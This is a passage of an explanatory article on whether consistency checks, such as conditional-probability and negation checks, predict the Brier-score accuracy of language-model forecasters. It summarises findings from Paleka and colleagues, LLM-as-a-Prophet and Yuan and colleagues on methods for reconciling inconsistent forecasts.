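Forecasting allows a more direct test because each event eventually either happens or doesn't. Researchers measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

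In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. They then calculated the linear correlation between these measurements and the forecasters' Brier scores.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
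|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | -0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability check requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both. It predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check predicted accuracy on one set, but on the other, better results on the check went with worse accuracy. This is probably because the negation check is easier to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes it, since its answers for A and not-A add up to 100%. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

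Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and report, for comparison, that the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the same two sets. The conditional check correlated much more strongly with them. With so few forecasters, though, the figures could change considerably in another sample.

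They also tested whether making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate. Their program asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

Simple checks also do little to separate accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones once most models pass them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested scored very well on two basic rules. One was that a price cannot be more likely to exceed a higher threshold than a lower one. For example, Bitcoin cannot be more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000.

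Yuan and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy most clearly. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from 2026, generated logically related questions for each, and compared ways of reconciling the answers. Some forecasts had to add up to 100%, and others had to follow an order, as in the election example.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
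|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | -9.3% | -86% | -83% |
| Average of ten runs of the forecaster | -6.6% | -42% | -53% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | -2.8% | -100% | -100% |
| Language model without training for the task | +4.0% | -100% | -100% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts worse, and the most accurate method left some contradictions. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on information about why the forecasts disagreed. For a chess engine, the closest equivalent is the record of the lines each search examined, which could reveal the search that missed a refutation.
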